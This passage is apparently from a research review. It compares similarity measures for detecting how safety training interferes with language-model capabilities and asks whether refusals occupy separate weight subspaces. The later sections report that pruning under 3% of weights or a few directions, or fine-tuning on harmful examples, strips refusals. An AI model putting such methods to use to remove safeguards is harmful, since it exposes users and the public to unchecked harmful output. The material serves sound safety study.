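Suppose X has singular values (10, 1, 1), and training erases the two weak directions, leaving Y with (10, 0, 0). CKA is 100 × 100 / √(10,002 × 10,000), or 0.9999. In CCA, the first correlation is 1 and the other two are 0, so the mean correlation is 1/3. The last column of the table below shows a different change, in which training keeps all three directions but makes the strongest one weak and a weak one strong.

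| Measure | (10, 1, 1) and (10, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.333 | 1 |
| PWCCA, if each neuron follows one direction | 0.833 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.020 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.020 | 1.59 |

The erased directions held about 2% of the variance. If the later layers used one of them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, erasing it would destroy that distinction, but CKA would fall by only 0.0001. Procrustes distance would rise by 1% of its range, which is small but about a hundred times the change in CKA. CCA has the opposite weakness, because it responds strongly to the loss of a direction but not to any change in the strength of a direction that survives.

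Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a general rule for principal components, which are the singular directions of a centred table ranked by variance. If noise replaces component k, and λᵢ is the variance of component i, then

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ²

The similarity score underlying Procrustes distance has the same formula as CKA, but without the squares. A component with a tenth of the variance of the strongest one therefore counts for a hundredth as much in CKA and a tenth as much in the Procrustes score.

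### Ding and colleagues' tests against behaviour

Ding and colleagues started with two simple checks on BERT to find out which measures track behaviour. A good measure should give a small distance between models that differ only in random seed, and a large one when a representation has lost important information.

PWCCA failed the check on seeds because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of a second model, trained from a different seed, than from any other layer of the first model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were four or five layers apart.

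To test whether each measure detects lost information, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, weakest first, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to read a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between two random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85% deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

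In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues expressed these checks as correlations. For each collection of representations, they used the most accurate one as the reference. They measured how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the two measurements. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by difference in accuracy.

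| What varied | Accuracy test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe for sentiment (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Shifted data: HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
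| Both seeds | Shifted data: antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Shifted data: numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance for its consistency. But the measures' average scores are close, and Procrustes came first in only one of the six tests, so the kind of change is a better guide to choosing a measure than the overall ranking. CKA did best when the layer varied, and PWCCA did best when components were removed.

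The HANS test is the closest to the problem of interference. It used 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one part of HANS, which tests whether models rely on superficial word overlap. The distances predicted some of this difference even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on familiar sentences, but a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

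When the pre-training seeds varied as well, every correlation fell below 0.25. In the numbers test, the relationship was not statistically significant for most layers. Correlations for image classifiers tested on corrupted images were similarly low, at 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.041 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies in these tests may have varied too little to rank, or that variation from two kinds of seed is harder to account for. None of the experiments involved value training or chat models.

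### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a much wider comparison in *ReSi*, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering language, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare the distances between models' representations with differences in the models' accuracy or individual predictions. For three others, the researchers trained groups of models to differ in a known way, for example by training some of them on random labels, and checked whether a measure could separate the groups. The last test checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

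No measure was best on every test. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance was in the top half for all three. An overall ranking can hide a lot of variation, as the results for BERT on sentiment classification in the table below show. The first two columns of numbers are Spearman correlations, and the other two measure how well the scores separate groups of models, with 1 for perfect separation. Jaccard similarity is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common.

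| Measure | Accuracy difference | Difference in output probabilities | Random labels | Shortcut features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

CKA tracked how differently two models answered fairly well, but it didn't track the difference in their accuracies. This may be partly because the models differed only in their seeds, so there was little difference in accuracy to detect. The distinction still matters for interference, because value training is supposed to change some answers, and a measure that tracks changed answers doesn't show whether the model has become worse at anything.

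Small choices in preparing the data also had large effects. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on the random-labels test with activations scaled to size one and 0.86 without that scaling, so the overall size of the activations evidently carried information that scaling removed. ReSi used only the last hidden layer and classification tasks, and its largest language model had 1.7 billion weights.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

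A stronger objection to CKA is that it can move while behaviour stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of the data points move together in one direction and the rest stay where they are. Let r be the fraction that stays, with r at most one half. As the distance moved grows, CKA between the old and new tables approaches

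[r / (1 − r)] × [‖average of the unmoved points‖² / average squared length of all points] × √D

D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the points effectively occupy. If half of the points stay, the first factor is 1. With a second factor of 0.05 and a D of 16, CKA then falls towards 1 × 0.05 × √16 = 0.2. But if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement, the shift doesn't change anything the network computes afterwards.

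Davari and colleagues took a network that classifies small images and moved the last-layer representations of one class further away from the boundaries that separated it from the others. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the old and new representations dropped to about zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image out of 10,000 far enough also lowered CKA.

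They then retrained the network to give whatever CKA values they chose while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was originally 85.9%. It was 85.5% after they made the similarity between all pairs of layers as high as possible, and 85.4% after they made the similarity as low as possible. They could also make the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree. In the network with artificially high similarity, training had moved part of one class away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

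Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't optimise CKA, so this proves only that such changes are possible. But value training might produce one naturally. Safety training teaches a model to treat harmful requests differently, possibly by shifting their representations in the same direction. CKA on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts could then fall sharply without any loss of capability.

Cloos and colleagues showed the opposite failure, where the score is high but information is missing. They adjusted random noise step by step to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, the CKA score came close to 1 while a classifier was still worse at telling from the synthetic data than from the real data whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion. On a version of Procrustes similarity scaled from 0 to 1, a score of about 0.5 was enough to preserve that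 information for one dataset, but another needed more than 0.8. In the dataset they used to compare the two measures, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa.

CKA can also be low when two models agree on the order of all distances between inputs, and therefore on every input's nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two such models can fall below a CKA threshold because one stretches large distances more than small ones.

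### What CKA unrelated representations produce

Like subspace overlap, CKA needs a baseline. A simple one comes from shuffling the rows of Y, so that each prompt's representation in one model lines up with a random prompt's representation in the other. The averaging argument for random subspaces applies here too, and gives

average CKA after shuffling = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1)

where D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios of the two centred tables. With 300 prompts and a participation ratio of 10 in both models, the baseline is 0.03. It rises quickly if the activations spread over many dimensions. For pure Gaussian noise with 4,096 neurons and 300 prompts, the participation ratio is about 279, and two unrelated tables have a CKA of about 0.93.

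The shuffle takes very little computation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers and 0.02 after shuffling, so the similarity in that case was real.

Shuffling doesn't remove similarity that comes from the network's design or from the prompts. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. CKA was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), though mathematics problems showed the reverse pattern. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). A high CKA between independently trained models is therefore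 poor evidence that they share abilities.

### A model and its own fine-tuned copy

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that separately trained models may carry out the same computation on different axes, so it makes sense to ignore rotations when comparing them. Studying interference, however, means comparing one model before and after training. The fine-tuned copy starts with the same neurons as the original, and its later layers start with the same weights for reading them. Training therefore caused any rotation between the two, and the measure should not ignore it.

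Suppose neuron 1 is active on harmful requests, neuron 2 is active on requests for code, and later layers produce a refusal whenever neuron 1 is active. If fine-tuning swapped the activity of these two neurons and left the later layers alone, the model would comply with harmful requests and refuse to write code. CKA would still be 1 and Procrustes distance 0, because both measures ignore the order of neurons. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the more general point that rotating a layer's activations in a trained network keeps CKA at 1 but can greatly change the loss, because the rest of the network was trained on the original axes.

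Centring can hide an even simpler change, in which fine-tuning adds the same vector to every prompt's activations. If that vector lies in a direction that makes later layers produce a refusal, the model could start refusing everything, and CCA, PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance would all show no change.

With a fine-tuned copy, none of this information has to be thrown away. Since the neurons correspond, the total change ‖Y − X‖², calculated before centring or scaling, splits into three parts:

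1. a shift common to all prompts, equal to n times the squared distance between the two average activations
2. a part that rotating the centred tables can remove
3. the remaining squared Procrustes distance between the centred, unscaled tables

Procrustes distance measures only the third part. The parts sum to the raw activation change, which researchers also use to predict forgetting. Whether any of the parts affects behaviour depends on the later layers, which may have changed to compensate. Movement along a direction with a known role, such as refusal, can matter more than the total change.

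Ding and colleagues' figure of 97% came from comparing each deletion with the distance between separately pre-trained models. Two fine-tuned copies of one model are normally much closer together, so a far smaller drop in CKA could be meaningful. A suitable baseline would be the distance between copies fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. With that baseline, CKA would be more sensitive than the 97% figure suggests, although weak directions would still have very little effect on it.

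### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

Most comparisons of representations before and after training come from ordinary fine-tuning, and they consistently show that the later layers change most. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that the early layers of fine-tuned translation models stayed almost identical to the original by CKA. At layer 36, copies fine-tuned for different languages often had a CKA above 0.95 with each other on source text, but some scores fell below 0.20 on target text. A single figure for the change at layer 36 would therefore depend almost entirely on which text the researchers chose.

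The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the most important for the model's behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to seven billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated each internal connection's importance by how much the correct answer's lead would shrink if the connection carried corrupted input. The important connections clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns or representations had changed most. A low CKA in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that an ability depending on that layer has declined.

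A large change can also have good and bad effects at once. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), versions of Llama-3-8B whose final layer differed more from the original by CKA tended to predict held-out text less well (correlation 0.35), but they also tended to reach a lower loss in their further training. Both results would follow if the models that learned most from the new data also forgot most, and CKA alone can't distinguish learning from forgetting.

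One way to make CKA more specific is to compare its change on different kinds of prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a base model with a fine-tuned copy by dividing their CKA distance (1 − CKA) on 300 harmful prompts by their distance on 300 harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means that the representations of harmful prompts changed more. In a three-billion-parameter model, the ratio reached 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. It also reached 2.21 in some early layers, but the paper treats those ratios as noise because the distances were below 0.035. Another weakness of the ratio is that harmful prompts may vary less in topic than harmless ones, and CKA depends on how the variance of a prompt set is distributed.

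The most direct evidence on value training comes from comparing models with people instead of with earlier versions of themselves. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is closely related to CKA. They computed how similar a model's representations were for each pair of actions, such as a killing and a slap, and correlated these similarities with ones derived from human moral judgements. They then trained four models on 251,334 such judgements in two ways, with DPO and with their own method, which trains the representations directly to match the human pattern.

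DPO quickly taught the models to give the right moral judgements but barely changed RSA, and the models became easier to attack. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench test rose from 26.17% to 37.58%. Training the representations directly raised RSA in all four models from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, and cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B to 14.72%. It changed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 1.87 points.

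Across the starting model and 20 checkpoints from the direct training, RSA explained 86% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's attack success rate. This relationship is much stronger than any in Ding and colleagues' tests of shifted data, but it comes from successive points in one training run meant to raise RSA. Under DPO, attack success rose while RSA hardly changed, so monitoring RSA alone would have missed the loss of safety.

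## Why can weight-space measures give opposite answers about the same update?

Measures that compare weights don't need prompts, which removes one source of disagreement. But before applying a formula, a researcher has to choose which matrices to compare, how many of their directions to keep, and whether to look at a layer's inputs or outputs. Changing any one of these choices can move a score from near 1 to near 0. Overlap scores also always discard some information, including whether two updates push the model in the same or opposite directions.

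### Whole weights or updates

Weight-space measures can give opposite answers because some compare a whole weight matrix before and after training, while others compare the updates from two kinds of training. Suppose the original matrix has strength 10 along e₁ and 8 along e₂. Starting from this matrix, safety training adds a strength of 0.4 along e₃, and mathematics training separately adds 0.4 along e₄. The two strongest directions are e₁ and e₂ in all three matrices, so comparing whole weights gives an overlap of 1, while comparing the updates gives an overlap of 0.

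Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CERSA*, compared whole weights in ViT-Large, an image classifier. Their method saves memory by fine-tuning only within the strongest directions of the pre-trained weights, so they wanted to show that ordinary fine-tuning also stays within those directions. They fine-tuned all the weights on eight datasets, then kept enough directions of each attention query, key and value matrix to hold 95% of its squared size. The directions kept from the original and fine-tuned matrices overlapped by more than 99.5% on every dataset, on both the input and output sides.

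This result reveals little about the update, because both matrices contain the same original weights and the update is small next to them. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports updates 1% to 13% of the size of the weights in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned language models. A high overlap also doesn't mean that the model kept its abilities. When Ge and colleagues fully fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on three others, accuracy fell by an average of 17.8% of its original value. Some of that drop may have come from matrices whose overlap they didn't measure.

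Altaf tested a related whole-weight measure, effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses. Adding random noise to Qwen3-0.6B, matched in size to the model's real post-training update, changed the effective rank by 0.5% but cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced an assistant that scored 64.5%. Effective rank can therefore stay nearly the same whether or not the model still works.

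For diagnosing interference, it is usually better to compare updates than whole weights, but updates need their own checks. Subtracting the wrong base model gives a matrix that looks much like a real update. Altaf found this with OLMo 2 1B, whose fine-tuned version had a cosine of 0.00 with the main published version of its base. Comparing whole weights can catch this mistake, since the cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven base and instruction-tuned pairs. Whole weights can also reveal intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that resemble none in the original matrix.

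Rounding can also distort these measures, because developers often store weights in a 16-bit format, which can erase small changes. In the update from OLMo 2's DPO stage, 39% of the entries are exactly zero, and only 13% of the singular values are larger than rounding error alone could produce. An overlap score that used many directions of this update could be comparing rounding errors.

### How many directions to keep

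*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a single SFT run rotated a model's leading input directions away from those of the original model. The rotation was 0° for the top 8 directions, 0.09° for the top 16, 0.88° for the top 384 and 13.9° for the top 512.

Choosing the number of directions by an energy threshold, instead of fixing it, doesn't avoid the problem. After Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples, an average of 54% of the available directions were needed to hold 90% of an update's energy. In a square matrix of width 896, that is about 485 directions, and two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 0.54. With only the top 16 directions, the expected overlap is 0.018. A score of 0.5 would therefore be no better than chance with the energy threshold, but almost 30 times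 chance with the top 16 directions.

Using a small fixed number of directions can also mislead, because it leaves out most of an update's energy. These updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which together hold most of the energy. Whether an update looks concentrated or diffuse therefore depends on how much of the tail the researcher counts. In Altaf's instruction update, 97% of the available directions had singular values above 1% of the largest, but 79% had singular values above 10% of it.

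The overlap between repeated runs is a more realistic upper reference than 1. On the Qwen model, with 16 output directions, two runs on the same kind of data but with different seeds and samples overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32. Runs on different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia articles and code) overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, about two thirds as much as the repeated runs.

### When singular values are close

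Unstable singular vectors may explain part of the difference between repeated runs. For example, a symmetric matrix might have singular values 1.00, 0.99 and 0.10 along e₁, e₂ and e₃. Adding 0.01 to the entries that link e₁ with e₂ and e₂ with e₃ is a change as small as a new random seed might cause. It turns the top two singular vectors by about 32° each, but tilts the plane through them by only 0.6°.

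Directions of nearly equal strength can also swap ranks after a single training step, and Jin and colleagues give this as a reason to compare subspaces instead of individual vectors.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved in 1970, limits how far such directions can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form for the j-th direction of a symmetric matrix:

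sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

Here E is the change to the matrix, and ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. The λs are the matrix's eigenvalues in decreasing order, which in this example equal the strengths. The denominator is the gap between the j-th eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour. For the strongest vector in the example, ‖E‖ is 0.014 and the gap is 0.01, so the right-hand side is 2.8. A sine can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this vector.

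For a block of directions, only the gaps at the edges of the block affect the bound. The plane through e₁ and e₂ has an edge gap of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so the bound limits its tilt to 2.6°. The small gap between 1.00 and 0.99 doesn't matter because both directions are inside the block. Weight updates generally aren't symmetric, but Yu and colleagues prove a version of the bound for any matrix. It uses gaps between squared singular values and multiplies the numerator by 2σ₁ + ‖E‖, where σ₁ is the largest singular value.

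A subspace is therefore stable only if the researcher cuts the list of singular values at a clear gap, and long-tailed updates have few clear gaps. In a matrix with 896 singular values, the gaps between neighbours add up to at most σ₁, so the average gap is at most about 0.1% of σ₁. A cut at an arbitrary rank in the tail usually separates directions of almost equal strength, and a slightly different training run could change which ones are kept.

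The theorem gives a worst-case bound, so a small gap allows a large rotation but does not guarantee one. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a tighter bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the matrix, so random noise may rotate a subspace less than the classical bound allows.

### Output or input directions

A safety update could map input direction e₁ to output direction e₃, while a mathematics update maps e₂ to e₃. Their output directions (left singular vectors) would have an overlap of 1, and their input directions (right singular vectors) would have an overlap of 0.

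There are arguments for comparing updates by their input directions and by their output directions. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) uses input directions to study how to merge several fine-tuned models by adding their updates. If two updates respond to the same input direction, a single input activates both, and their effects can add up or cancel. Across eight image-classification tasks, the input directions overlapped by 0.179 on average, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

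But updates with separate input directions can still interfere. A harmful request that involves mathematics might produce activations along both e₁ and e₂, and then both updates would change the output along e₃. Output overlap would detect this risk, but input overlap would not. The updates don't interfere on prompts that activate only one of the two directions.

When Altaf repeated the overlap measurements with input directions instead of output directions, the pairs of runs kept the same order, but runs on different data overlapped less. The random baselines can also differ. For a matrix with 4,864 outputs and 896 inputs, 16 random directions have an expected overlap of 0.003 on the output side and 0.018 on the input side.

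### The loss of sign and size

In terms of singular vectors, the dot product of two updates is

Δ₁·Δ₂ = Σᵢⱼ sᵢtⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

where s and t are the singular values of the two updates, u and u′ their output directions, and v and v′ their input directions. Output overlap keeps only the terms (uᵢ·u′ⱼ), and it squares them. The squaring removes the sign, and the strengths and input directions drop out altogether. The cosine divides the dot product by the sizes of both updates, so it keeps the sign but not the size.

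The table compares an update S, with strength 2 from e₁ to e₁ and 1 from e₂ to e₂, with five others.

| Second update | Overlap, either side | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| −S | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 100 × S | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| S with its two input directions exchanged | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 1 along e₁ and −2 along e₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If S came from safety training, adding −S would undo that training exactly, and adding 100 × S would probably wreck the model. Yet overlap is 1 in every row. The last row also shows a weakness of the other two measures. The update reinforces S along e₁ and opposes it along e₂, and the two effects cancel in the sum.

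One of Altaf's experiments shows the loss of sign in real value training. Altaf ran DPO twice from the same starting model, each time on a different sample of 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A control run used the first sample with the two answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the real runs picked the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time, and the control run picked it 51% of the time.

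The overlap was 0.28 between the two real runs and 0.27 between the first real run and the control, so it barely distinguished the second real run from the control. The cosines for the same pairs were 0.084 and 0.040, but these aren't quite comparable because the first real run and the control trained on the same texts. The second real run allows a fairer comparison because it shared 16% of its data with each of the others. Its cosine was 0.084 with the first real run and 0.001 with the control. This is a single control run on a model with half a billion weights, but researchers would want to know whether two updates agree in a case like this.

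An update's size can affect capabilities even when its direction stays the same. Altaf scaled Qwen3-0.6B's whole post-training update, multiplying each matrix's update by a factor that averaged 0.75. This left every subspace unchanged, and the cosine between each matrix's old and new updates was 1. Accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond science questions fell by about three points, though that drop could be chance.

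Of the three measures, the dot product is the closest to g·d, the first-order term for predicting interference. If capability training moves the weights roughly against the capability's gradient, a value-training update with a positive dot product should lower the capability loss, and one with a negative dot product should raise it. Overlap can't show whether the loss will rise or fall. Xia acknowledges the same limit in merging, describing overlap as a measure of redundancy, not of whether two tasks need opposite changes.

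Cosines can mislead in other ways, as when they are near zero for LoRA updates that learn the same thing from different random starts. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which uses both cosines and subspace overlap to trace how released models are related, describes subspace overlap as more robust when someone has deleted some of a model's weights. Reporting both therefore takes little extra work and guards against different errors.

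### Averaging over layers

A model has hundreds of matrices, and most papers average the matrices' scores into one number, which depends on how the matrices are weighted. Suppose nine matrices each have an overlap of 0.02 and an update of size 1, while a tenth has an overlap of 0.9 and an update of size 9. The plain average is 0.11. Weighting by update size gives 0.46, and weighting by squared update size gives 0.81.

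*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), which compares LoRA updates learned from different teacher models, weights each matrix by the size of its update so that matrices training barely changed don't dominate the result. But a small update in a sensitive layer can do more harm than a large one elsewhere, and this weighting would hide it. Averaging cosines can also cancel real effects. Two layers at +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, the same as two layers whose updates are unrelated. Reporting the scores by layer and matrix type avoids both problems.

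### Directions the model rarely uses

Even a careful comparison of updates treats a direction that appears in nearly every prompt like one that hardly ever appears. For an input x, an update Δ changes the layer's output by Δx. The average squared change over many inputs is

Σ sᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ

where C is the average of xxᵀ. The factor vᵢᵀCvᵢ measures how strongly typical activations point along input direction vᵢ.

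If a safety update responds equally strongly to e₁ and e₂, and a mathematics update responds to e₁ and e₃, their input overlap is 0.5. When the average squared activation is 100 along e₁ and 1 along e₂, the shared direction e₁ accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the safety update's effect on the output. When the average squared activation along e₁ is 0.01 instead, the shared direction accounts for only 1%. Multiplying each update by the square root of C before the SVD includes this weighting in the overlap score.

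The weighting makes the measure depend on the choice of prompts again. A direction that the model uses only to recognise harmful requests will have a tiny average activation on ordinary text, so it would get almost no weight. A researcher therefore has to include harmful prompts in the sample to diagnose damage to refusals, and prompts about code to diagnose damage to coding.

Some evidence suggests that the parts of a model an ability uses are mostly different from the parts that fine-tuning changes most. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) selected the top 1% of channels (single positions in the activation vector) for an ability by differences in activation, and separately selected the 1% whose weights had changed most in fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two sets shared only 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels, compared with about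 1% expected by chance.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) connects use to forgetting more directly, in ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. Across four experimental conditions, the more the representations of new and stored facts overlapped before training, the more forgetting the training caused. A penalty on KL divergence also reduced forgetting, while a penalty on the size of the weight change didn't. Four conditions are few, but both results suggest that weight changes of the same size can be harmless or harmful depending on what the model stores along the changed directions.

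Activation weighting accounts only for a layer's inputs, however. A change in the layer's output matters only if later layers respond to it, which the curvature of the loss also captures. Curvature can make orthogonal updates interfere. Suppose two updates each move a different weight by 1, starting from a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. If the curvature is 1 along each weight and the interaction between them is 0.9, either update alone raises the loss by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.9. With an interaction of −0.9, together they raise it by only 0.1. Subspace overlap and cosine are zero in both cases.

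## Do safety and capability occupy separate subspaces?

If refusals depended on a few directions that other abilities didn't use, developers could protect those directions during later training and avoid much of the interference. Some papers report such directions, and others find no sign of them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a safety subspace can be small without being separate from capabilities. The evidence on both sides is about refusals, mostly in open-weight models with one to thirteen billion parameters.

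### Weights and directions that only refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, started the debate with the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. They collected harmful requests with the model's refusals, and ordinary instructions with anything safety-related filtered out. They then estimated how much the model's behaviour on each set depends on each of its weights, mainly with a measure called the SNIP score:

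importance of weight w = average over examples of |w × slope of the loss with respect to w|

This approximates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. A weight counted as safety-critical if it was in the top q% for refusals but outside the top p% for ordinary instructions.

For directions, they used a method they call ActSVD. It multiplies a layer's weight matrix W by the inputs X that the layer receives while the model processes the answers, then applies SVD to the result, WX. The leading output directions account for most of what the layer produces on that data. If Πˢ projects onto the leading directions for refusals and Πᵘ onto those for ordinary instructions, the part of the matrix to remove is

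(I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

This takes the part of W that matters for refusals and subtracts whatever lies in the subspace for following ordinary instructions, which the paper calls utility.

Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. This rate is the share of harmful requests answered without a standard refusal phrase. Average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 originally. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. Wei and colleagues also removed only the top six safety directions, after subtracting the top 96 utility directions. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58.

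Without the subtraction, removing just the top safety direction cut accuracy to 0.38, and removing the highest-scoring safety weights cut it to about 0.35. Random guessing on these six tests would give about 0.375, so both changes wiped out all measurable ability. The directions that matter most for refusals are therefore also essential for the abilities these tests measure. Accuracy "above 0.50" is also less reassuring when compared with guessing, since a model at 0.50 has lost about 40% of its lead over guessing.

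The subtraction also guarantees that the remainder is orthogonal to the utility subspace, so its orthogonality is not evidence of separation. In pair A from the earlier example, the safety plane (e₁ and e₃) and the capability plane (e₁ and e₂) share e₁, but subtracting the capability plane from the safety plane still leaves e₃. Removing the remainder stopped most refusals while leaving most of the accuracy, and this result is the evidence of separation.

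Wei and colleagues also measured the overlap before subtraction. They compared the top 5% of weights for safety and for utility using the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. They compared the top 100 directions for each using normalised overlap. Both scores were lower in the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between positions. Part of the difference in normalised overlap could come from chance overlap, which is 0.009 for two of the three MLP matrices in the 7B model, with 11,008 outputs each, and 0.024 for an attention matrix with 4,096. The Jaccard index has the same chance value in both types of layer, about 0.026, so the lower MLP scores on that index make the pattern more credible.

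In a last experiment, they froze the top-ranked safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. Even with 48% of all weights frozen, training on 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94%, the same as with nothing frozen. With 10 examples, freezing the same share lowered the rate from 53% to 34%. Refusals may depend on a small set of weights, but fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals without changing those weights.

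### Later reports of low-rank safety structure

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, applied SVD to the gradients of four chat models on safety examples. The top 20 directions held 86% to 95% of a gradient's squared norm. The gradient from a single general refusal had a subspace overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient from a larger set.

This would explain why training on one refusal was enough to restore safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and further training on the refusal brought it down to zero. Changing the weights along only the top 20 directions also restored safety.

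These figures don't show that low rank is special to safety, because the paper lists them only for safety gradients. The rank of a weight matrix's gradient on one example can't exceed the number of tokens in that example, so any short example gives a low-rank gradient. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares safety gradients with gradients for ordinary tasks, and reports that the latter span a much broader space. It also finds that the safety and utility subspaces are often negatively correlated, so the two kinds of training push in conflicting directions. Safety gradients can therefore be low-rank and still interfere with capabilities.

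Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *LSSF* that the safety subspace is stable during fine-tuning and isolated from general capabilities. They fine-tuned a model on 500 harmful answers and reversed the weight update to get a "safety vector". They then projected this vector onto the model's leading output directions for refusals, which they found with a version of ActSVD, and added the result to models that had lost their safety.

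After fine-tuning to classify news articles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 4% of harmful requests on AdvBench. Adding the projected safety vector raised refusals to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. An existing method that adds the whole safety vector reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy, so the projection evidently removed something that was damaging the model. However, classifying news articles requires few of a model's abilities, so preserving accuracy on that task is weak evidence that the subspace is isolated from capabilities in general.

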